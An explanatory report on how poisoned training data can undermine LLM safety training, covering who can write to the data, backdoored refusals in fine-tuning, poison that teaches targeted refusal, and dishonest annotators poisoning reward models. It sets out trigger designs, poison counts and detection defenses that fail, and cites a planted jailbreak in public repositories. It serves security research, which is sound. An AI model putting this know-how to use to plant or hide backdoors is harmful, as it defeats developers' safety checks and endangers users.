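# Safety Training That Shares Its Data Channel With an Attacker

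## How safe behavior is trained, and who can write to the training data

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large number of examples. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then train the model further to work as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to behave safely. It learns to refuse harmful requests, to rank the developer's instructions above instructions found in a web page, and to admit when it does not know an answer. Each of these tendencies is a safety disposition. The model learns them from data rather than from programmed rules, and some of that data comes from people and systems outside the developer's full control. Anyone who can add to the data or change it, directly or through a source the developer collects from, has write access to the channel that teaches the safe behavior.

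### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model. Post-training, which covers everything after the model has learned general language, uses far less data. Most companies keep their training methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of its data and code for one family of models. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, two shorter stages that strengthen particular skills, and then post-training in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

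Supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before. In a refusal example, the prompt might ask how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the response declines and offers other help. With enough of these pairs, the model also declines requests that weren't in the training set. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks this effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.0% in the Instruct version, which answers without a visible chain of reasoning. Preference training raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning.

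Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers can use the judgments to train a reward model, which later scores answers during reinforcement learning, or apply them to the language model directly, most often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The instruction hierarchy, the learned rule about whose instructions win, lends itself to this format. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, rank the sources of instructions as system, developer, user and tool, where tool messages carry search results, web pages and the output of other programs. Their exact rule starts from $B_0$, the set of all possible responses. Going down the ranking, the instructions of role $i$ allow a set of responses $C_i$, and

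$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction therefore applies only if the model can follow it without violating any higher-ranking instruction. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) applies this rule in one of its training pairs. The system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The preferred answer puts the user's message in tags without following it, and the rejected answer returns the system message with its case swapped. After training on 9,544 such pairs, the share of its performance that Qwen3.5-9B,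 an open model, kept when instructions conflicted rose by an average of 34.3 points. A short program generated both answers and labeled them as preferred or rejected. If someone had reversed the labels, the same procedure would have taught the model to let users override the developer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a fixed program that checks the answer. The grades affect whether the model learns to admit ignorance. If "I don't know" and an invented fact both score −1, training favors neither. *TruthRL* (2025) scores the admission 0 and the invention −1, so training favors the admission. Honesty can also be taught at other stages. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using supervised fine-tuning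 to teach a model that reads images a standard sentence for admitting ignorance, then strengthening the habit with pairs that rank the honest refusal above a made-up answer.

### Who writes the data

Many parties besides the developer supply what these stages consume.

| Writer | Stage reached | What the writer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and crowd workers | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training | Example answers; judgments between answers |
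| Publishers of open datasets | Every stage | Prompts, and often answers and labels |
| Customers of fine-tuning services | A further round of fine-tuning on a finished model | The whole dataset for their own copy |
| Users who rate answers | Preference training, reinforcement learning | Their own prompts and ratings |
| Authors of web pages | Pretraining; training of agents that browse | Crawled text; text an agent reads during a recorded task |
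| Teacher models | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training | Answers that the new model imitates |
| Insiders | Every stage | Potentially anything, including filters and records |

In practice, a single training set can combine these sources. The fine-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, has 2,268,468 prompts. About 90,000 are safety prompts from three public datasets. Almost exactly as many come from two public collections: WildChat, which records people's conversations with a chatbot, and OpenAssistant, for which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the replies. Ettinger and colleagues generated the answers to both groups with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from another company. An attacker whose chat landed in WildChat would therefore have supplied only a prompt, while one who controlled DeepSeek R1 would have supplied the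 wording of the refusals.

No human judged the preference data for the same model. The team took the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds its hierarchy training examples from two widely used public instruction sets, Alpaca Cleaned and Dolly 15K, which provide both the users' requests and some of the lower-ranking documents. The publisher of either set could therefore put text into the safety examples themselves.

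Commercial developers disclose less, but they name the same kinds of writer. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists public datasets from Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face, private data from third parties, pages its own crawler collected, text from other models, employees' use of internal models, and users' chats when they allow it or send feedback. The summary does not specify which training stages use each source. According to the model's system card, crowd workers hired through data work platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names users, human trainers, researchers and partner organizations, along with synthetic data. OpenAI uses synthetic data increasingly, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are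 developed*.

The difficulty of writing to the training data varies greatly by stage. Pretraining is the most exposed because anyone can publish on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) extends the concern from a few known sources, such as Wikipedia, to text that outsiders can place on other people's sites. In at least one reported case (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, in *AI Integrity*), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and it later entered DeepSeek R1's training data and let users get past the model's safeguards. But an attacker who plants text this way cannot tell whether it will survive filtering or influence the model enough to matter.

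Banerjee and Aarne take nearly the opposite view of post-training. They argue that most of the data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access, except for users who game the thumbs-up button. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) agrees that arbitrary web participants cannot reach the later stages. That is probably right about strangers, but the table also includes contractors, dataset publishers and paying customers, who have legitimate access without being employees. An attacker also doesn't have to be the data's original author. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the security standards nonprofit OWASP, notes that attackers can alter data in storage, in transit between systems, or at the supplier before the developer receives it.

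### The training update has no term for origin

Once an example is in the training set, its author disappears from the calculation. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss averaged over the dataset, and the computer does so in small steps, each on a batch of $n$ examples. With $x_i$ for a prompt, $y_i$ for the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer, one basic step is

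$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In supervised fine-tuning, every weight $w_i$ equals 1. In reinforcement learning, $w_i$ typically measures how far an answer's reward is above the average for other answers to the same prompt. In DPO, each pair contributes a positive gradient for the preferred answer and a negative one for the rejected answer. The two gradients share a weight that grows when the model still favors the rejected answer.

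Training examples count unequally, but their weights depend on what they contain and how the model currently responds to them, not on who wrote them. The same rule applies to a refusal from the safety team and a line from an anonymous contributor. Developers can add weights based on source, and in a sense they already do. The Olmo 3 team repeated some mathematics prompts up to 16 times with different solutions. But they did this to improve the model's skills, and a weight chosen for usefulness doesn't protect against a dataset that looks useful but has a few bad entries.

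Because training sums the effects of all the examples, some changes should be easier for an attacker to make than others. If the attacker's examples show the model complying with ordinary harmful requests, they directly oppose the developer's examples of refusal, and the larger set should tend to prevail. If they show compliance only in some rare circumstance, they meet less opposition, because few or no clean examples cover that circumstance. Some opposition remains because the same parameters handle both kinds of input and refusals learned elsewhere carry over to some extent.

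### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

OWASP defines data poisoning as the manipulation of data that a model learns from in order to affect its behavior. Because the definition requires intent, a false claim that reached the web by accident is a quality problem, not an attack. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has placed or altered to affect the model's behavior. A backdoor is behavior chosen by the attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, but in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also include topics and languages, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior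 appears.

Usage varies across the field, although NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published a taxonomy and glossary for attacks on machine learning. Li and colleagues also count attacks that bypass training data by editing a model's parameters or distributing a tampered add-on. These attacks need different defenses because a perfectly clean dataset would not stop them.

For safety dispositions, the most useful distinction is between poison that weakens a disposition everywhere and poison that adds a hidden exception, or backdoor, to it. General weakening shows up on regular inputs. If a model answers 3% of 500 harmful requests unsafely before an attack and 30% afterwards, anyone who runs the test will see the change. A backdoor can leave the score on the same requests at 3%, because none of them contains the trigger. OWASP adds that inspecting the model offers little help, since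 it has no source code to review for a backdoor and people can't interpret its parameters by looking at them.

General weakening can also take the form of too much refusal. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds safety-style training data so that the model refuses harmless questions. If the model refuses only on one narrow subject, a general test may barely detect it, and the case begins to resemble a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that entirely benign fine-tuning data can also damage a model's safety training, so a bad score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that there was an attack.

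### The argument in five premises

The case for concern does not rest on any single experiment. It has a structure:

1. The safety disposition comes from data.
2. An attacker can write to that data.
3. The learner does not weigh data by its origin.
4. A small amount of poisoned data is enough.
5. Ordinary tests do not show the result.

If all five premises hold, someone with modest write access can alter a safety disposition, and the developer will release the model without knowing. Each premise is an empirical claim that may hold for one developer or stage and fail for another.

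The fall from 39.0% to 3.0% in Olmo 3 supports the first premise, but the released versions differ in both data and training objective, so the figures do not show how much of the fall came from the refusal examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the models compute a refusal internally. No method produced refusals that were spread across many components, left general ability intact, and were also easy to correct with small edits. The data may therefore determine what a model refuses without determining how easily an attacker can undo the refusal.

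The second premise, about write access, depends on the pipeline. A developer who accepted only signed data from known authors would narrow that access. The claim about origin follows from the formula for standard training, but it no longer holds if a developer makes the weights depend on the data's source.

The evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs is more mixed than people often assume, and saying that "a small amount" is enough means little without specifying the model and the attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which the same number of documents was enough to poison models of very different sizes. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites another in which a model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But when Li and colleagues tested several published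 attacks under uniform conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Backdoors that had transferred between languages almost perfectly in earlier work on larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

The fifth premise is strong for backdoors and weak for general weakening. Banerjee and Aarne draw the same distinction for political bias. They say evaluators will find a consistent slant if they ask enough questions, but a backdoor can stay dormant through the whole evaluation. How well the premise holds also depends on what a developer counts as an ordinary test.

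### Three degrees of sharing

"The same channel" can mean more or less closely shared data, and the difference affects which defenses are even possible.

The sharing is closest when safety examples and poisoned examples are in the same dataset. A training run shuffles them together and sums their gradients from the first step to the last, so the developer has no point at which training on one kind has finished and training on the other has not begun. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set has this form, since it contains both safety prompts and public chats.

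In a looser arrangement, safety data and outside data enter in successive steps of the same training stage. For instance, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads data for another round of supervised fine-tuning on a model that the developer has already fine-tuned to refuse. Order matters here because the developer's refusals survive only in the parameters, and nothing in the new round reinforces them unless the service mixes fresh safety examples into the customer's data. The developer may also run a safety round last. This should repair a general weakening of refusals, but a hidden exception is harder to remove because the repair data will rarely include its trigger.

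In the loosest form of sharing, poison enters through web text in pretraining, while safety training happens in post-training. Earlier experiments suggest that post-training may not remove the poison's effects. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites two in which behavior that researchers had planted in a small fraction of the pretraining text survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough in one of these experiments.

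Different training stages can also share data sources. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the training before post-training. WildChat supplied 83,054 prompts for supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 40,701 for its preference training, and all three public safety datasets appear in both steps. An attacker who altered prompts in one of these collections before the team downloaded it could have reached both stages with a single edit.

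## Refusal examples and poisoned examples in one fine-tuning set

The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set mixes safety prompts and text from strangers in one shuffled collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built smaller collections of this kind to test how many poisoned examples it takes to give a model a hidden exception to its refusals, and whether that number changes as the clean data grows. Most of the paper is about pretraining, but the fine-tuning experiments are the most directly relevant to refusal.

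### What the datasets contained

The attacker in these experiments can add examples to a supervised fine-tuning set but controls nothing else about the training. The aim is a model that complies with harmful requests when a trigger is present and refuses them otherwise. Each dataset mixes three kinds of example:

- harmless examples, which pair ordinary questions with helpful answers;
- refusal examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals and play the part of the developer's safety data;
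- poisoned examples, which pair harmful questions that contain the trigger with harmful answers.

In a set of $n$ examples with $n_h$ harmless ones, the numbers of refusals $n_r$ and poisoned examples $n_p$ are always equal:

$$n_r = n_p = \frac{n - n_h}{2}.$$

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that already refuses most harmful requests, for one pass through the data in batches of 32. It repeated some experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, where the details of the training aren't visible. Both models are old and weak by 2026 standards.

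Three measures describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model answers. Clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that it refuses. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of harmful requests with a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger that it refuses. An attacker wants all three to be high.

One Llama model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but refused 100% of those without it and 93% of those with a near-trigger. A developer who tested it only on harmful requests without the trigger would have seen no failures.

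Other tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 95% to 50% without poison and to 75% with it. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound harmful, the poisoned model appeared the most cautious, with a refusal rate of 39%, compared with 29% for the clean fine-tuned model and 6% for the original.

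### The count matters far more than the share

Souly and colleagues varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples largely determined success. Their paper also fits an equation to the Llama results. With $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples,

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent shrinks toward zero very quickly as $\beta$ grows, and the size of the dataset then stops mattering. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives the last column below.

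| Examples in the set | Share made up by 200 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples in an average batch of 32, if there are 200 | Poisoned examples needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 6.4 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.64 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.064 | 34 |

The same 200 examples make up 20% of the smallest set and 0.2% of the largest, but by this equation the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs rises only from 30 to 34. A developer who judged safety by percentage would wrongly conclude that the largest set is a hundred times safer than the smallest.

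These figures describe the trend better than they predict any single run. The equation levels off at 86%, below the 96% of the model described above, and Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range. Their equation for GPT-3.5-Turbo is even less reliable. In that experiment the trigger made the model answer in German, and the runs passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The published equation implies 32 to 37, a discrepancy that may be due to rounding. GPT-3.5-Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama on the harmful-request task, and the team could not determine why from outside OpenAI's system. Although the number needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes, it varies with training settings such as the learning rate. In the German task, with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose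 from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports the same pattern. It used a similar mix with matched refusals and found a threshold near 50 poisoned examples, for sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The way training updates are computed helps explain why the poisoned share of the dataset matters so little. When the batch size stays at 32, each poisoned example enters one step and has a weight of 1/32 in it, however large the dataset is. A larger dataset adds steps without weakening the ones that contain poison. The added steps can undo the poison's effect only if they change how the model responds to triggered harmful requests, and harmless questions about other subjects have little effect on those responses.

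The experiments show what poisoned examples do once they are in the fine-tuning set, but they provide no evidence on whether, or how often, an attacker could get even 50 of them into a commercial developer's set. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning the web.

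### Why extra refusals do not dilute a backdoor

Adding more refusal examples works against poison that has no trigger. If 200 examples teach compliance and 200 teach refusal of the same requests, the model fits the training data best by complying half the time. With 2,000 refusals, the best-fitting compliance rate falls to one in eleven.

A trigger removes the contradiction between the refusal examples and the poisoned examples. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model makes one choice for each harmful request, to refuse or to comply. The loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the choice in the training data. The loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and 4.61 when $p$ is 1%.

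| Behavior, with 99% confidence | Loss per refusal example | Loss per poisoned example | Average loss, 200 refusals and 200 poisoned | Average loss, 2,000 refusals and 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Always complies | 4.61 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 4.19 |
| Refuses without the trigger, complies with it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The additional refusals greatly increase the loss of a model that always complies. They also lower the average loss of a model that always refuses, but only because the average now includes more easy examples. That model's total loss on the 200 poisoned examples is about 921 in both mixes. Training can still remove nearly all of this loss by teaching the model the exception, and no refusal example counteracts this because none contains the trigger. Refusal examples containing the trigger would restore the contradiction,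 but the developer does not know the trigger.

Training a real model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger also makes it more likely to refuse those with it, which is probably one reason a handful of poisoned examples isn't enough. A large surplus of refusals might strengthen this effect and raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues did not test that, since they always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples and enlarged the datasets with harmless questions. The Olmo 3 set has roughly 90,000 safety prompts, so an attacker who added 200 poisoned examples would be outnumbered about 450 to one. The claim that more refusals fail to dilute a backdoor therefore rests on the argument about losses, with support from related experiments.

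One of these experiments suggests that clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each prompt included a particular name. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction and for prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question included the name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

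Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either one could account for the unusual behavior, and training favors the more prominent one, the task. Clean examples of the same task rule the task out and leave the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the learned backdoor is

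$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists assigning the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

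A refusal to a harmful request without the trigger differs from a poisoned example mainly in the trigger and the answer. By this reasoning, refusals could make a backdoor easier to learn. But Clarke and colleagues did not test refusals, and they worked with small models, mostly training compact add-ons called adapters rather than all the parameters. Their poisoned examples also had little effect by themselves, whereas training on openly harmful answers usually weakens refusals in general. In a further experiment closer to that case, training on risky financial advice made a model misbehave on every prompt, and adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misbehavior to prompts with the trigger. The confined misbehavior is worse for a developer who relies on ordinary tests, because those tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

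### The order of the examples

The near-constant count of poisoned examples holds when the data is shuffled, which is normal practice and the best case for the attacker. Souly and colleagues also tried putting the refusals and poisoned examples together, either before or after all the harmless examples.

When the harmful material came first, the attack mostly failed, since the harmless training that followed weakened the backdoor. When it came last, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well. With only 20, some of the effect survived when they came first, but the attack failed when they came last. The attack at the end also needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. The team has no good explanation, but suggests that harmless fine-tuning may move the model's parameters to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn.

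Under a common training schedule, in which the learning rate falls steadily toward zero over the run, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect because the last steps were too small. The schedule made little difference when the data was shuffled.

### Whether larger models learn poison faster

In the same paper's better-known pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. However, producing gibberish is not the kind of safety failure that refusal training addresses. In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models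 or to bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve.

Model size and clean data mostly grew together in these runs, so a constant count could hide two opposing effects: larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, while the additional clean text weakens what they learn. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) had already isolated the first effect in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by training 24 open models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples each. The datasets with poison contained 25 to 100 poisoned examples.

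Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster. On harmful requests, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.001). But that dataset had no trigger and no refusals, only harmful answers mixed with passages from books, so the result reflects a general weakening of refusal. The one backdoor task trained models to write insecure code if the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models also tended to learn this behavior faster, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger versions probably learned less of the harmful behavior, and the backdoor trend became significant when that family was excluded. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack on instruction data whose developers suggested that such a trend occurs because larger models follow instructions better.

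Later results do not settle into one pattern:

| Work | Model sizes | What the model learned | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaperon* | 1.5 to 24 billion | A harmless language switch, planted in pretraining | Success rose from over 89% to over 98% |
| *PoisonForge* | 2 to 32 billion | Mentions of a chosen name in selected tasks, from fine-tuning | No consistent relation |
| *Computational Propaganda* | 65 million to 1.3 billion | A preference planted in pretraining | Larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning |
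| *Agentic Backdoors* | 0.6 to 4 billion | A fixed output after a trigger, planted in pretraining | Success rose steadily |

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English and French models whose developers planted triggers in them for research. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning attacks, 10 poisoned examples in a set of about 1,000 gave an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the share of the poison's effect that survived fine-tuning fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend with model size and found no sign of it leveling off, but frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than any it tested.

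Whether larger models are more or less vulnerable thus seems to depend on the behavior, the training stage and what happens afterwards. These experiments give developers no reason to expect a larger model to be safer, though the fixed number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found does not imply that larger models are more vulnerable.

### Poison that teaches refusal

An attacker can also use poisoned examples to teach refusal, as the safety data does. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, the poisoned examples pair harmless questions about a chosen group or subject with refusals. The main training set has 10,000 examples: 8,500 general instructions, 300 genuine safety examples and 1,200 in the poisoned portion. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

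Unlike in the setting of Souly and colleagues, where the attacker slips examples into a developer's dataset, the attacker here trains an adapter on the poisoned set and shares it for others to use. The attacker also controls the length of training, and the main experiments ran for 100 passes through the data instead of one. The results are therefore better evidence of what such a mixture can teach a model than of what one contributor could achieve in a developer's own run.

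Across four Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the average refusal rate was between 87.75% and 90.5% on the targeted subjects and about 2% on unrelated subjects. The paper measures bias as the demographic parity difference, here the gap between the rates at which the model answers comparable questions about different groups. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap was about 88.5 percentage points.

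Smaller amounts of poison also worked. The team varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 12%, and at 2% the same model refused 68% of targeted questions. A narrower target required even less poison. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, or about 20 examples in a set of 10,000, the model refused 73% of questions about the Democratic Party's health policy. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, refused 76%.

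The bias carried over to applications. A model poisoned at a rate of 1% and then fine-tuned on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients refused 23% of medical questions from patients listed as South Asian. In a tool for screening job applicants, a model with the same poisoning rate rejected 27% of suitable résumés that named Stanford University, but 2% of the same résumés when they named another university instead.

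Genuine safety examples don't counteract the poison, because refusing dangerous requests doesn't conflict with refusing questions about lawyers. The model's score on harmful requests stays high, as it did in the paper's tests. Only helpful answers about the targeted subject would counteract the poison, and a general instruction set may contain few of them.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* also argues that refusal is a cheap behavior to teach. Let $p$ be the probability that the model already gives to some kind of response, and $\alpha$ the probability the attacker wants. The smallest change to the model's output distribution that achieves this, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

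$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

If an aligned model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time, raising that rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats from the original model. Teaching it to give a particular kind of answer 90% of the time, when it now produces that answer once in a million attempts, requires about 12.1 nats, and more if the wording must change too. The argument that refusal requires the smaller change depends on refusal being the likelier response at the start. The paper also claims this advantage for refusal whenever the new behavior alters the wording of the answers, but that condition is not sufficient, because raising an answer from 80% to 90% requires a smaller change than raising a rare refusal to 90%.

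A small change should also be hard to detect, and the defenses that the team tried mostly failed:

- A classifier that inspects the weights of adapters labeled all ten poisoned adapters harmless, although its training data included others poisoned in the same way. It caught adapters that carried conventional attacks.
- A detector that reads the model's internal activity scored between 98% and 100% on conventional backdoors, but 5% to 13% on the targeted refusals. The paper calls these figures accuracies. Guesswork would score about 50% on a balanced test, so they probably count only the poisoned prompts that the detector caught.
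- Discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would.
- Further training on 1,000 examples about cricket weakened the effect, but the models still refused 19% to 27% of targeted questions after 150 passes.

A separate test used federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. When one of ten participants used poisoned data, the combined model refused 58.75% of targeted questions on average. When two did, it refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party, and four methods for excluding or limiting suspicious updates reduced this only to 91–94%.

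The paper suggests that people check the refusal examples by hand. It says a few hundred are enough to keep a model safe, and a small team could read that many. It also acknowledges that the method does not scale, and the Olmo 3 set already contains hundreds of times as many safety prompts.

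## Poisoned human judgments in preference training

In supervised fine-tuning, a poisoned example contains the answer that the model learns to imitate. An attacker in preference training usually controls only a prompt and the choice between two answers that a model wrote. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how much this attacker can achieve. They assumed that one of the annotators a developer hires to make a model harmless is dishonest. Each annotator writes a prompt, receives two answers from the model, and is supposed to mark the less harmful one as better, as in the Anthropic data collection on which the experiment is based.

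### A reward model with a hidden exception

The dishonest annotator puts a trigger in some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a random share of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's public harmlessness data. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters as reward models on the data.

A reward model gives a score $r(p, x)$ to an answer $x$ for a prompt $p$. If $t$ is the trigger, the attack on the reward model succeeds when

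$$r(p, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad\text{but}\quad r(p + t, x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p + t, x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Accuracy here is the share of about 2,200 test comparisons in which the safe answer gets the higher score.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned comparisons | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, trigger | 13B accuracy, no trigger | 13B accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
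| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 430 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model's accuracy averages 75% on ordinary prompts and 44% on triggered ones. A figure below 50% means the model prefers the harmful answer more often than not. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changes at any poisoning rate.

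### Why the language model resists longer

Rando and Tramèr next used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They collected the language models' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in the language models only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share needed to compromise the reward model. This poisoning rate was the same for both sizes of language model.

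The difference comes from what the attacker controls in each phase:

1. During data collection, the attacker writes prompts and labels answers. The labels go straight into the reward model's training.
2. During reinforcement learning, the developer reuses the same prompts, including those with the trigger. The language model now writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker does neither.
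3. The poisoned reward model can therefore reinforce a harmful answer only after the language model happens to write one.
4. Meanwhile the clean prompts keep rewarding safe answers, and a penalty holds the model close to its starting point.

A simplified calculation shows how much the third step matters. Suppose the model complies with a triggered harmful request with probability $q$ and otherwise refuses. If the reward model scores compliance higher by $\Delta$, the average push toward compliance from one reinforcement learning sample, measured on the log-odds of complying, is $q(1-q)\Delta$. The push from one supervised example of compliance is $1-q$. When $q$ is 1% and $\Delta$ is 1, the supervised push is 100 times stronger, because the model rarely writes the compliant answer that would earn the higher reward.

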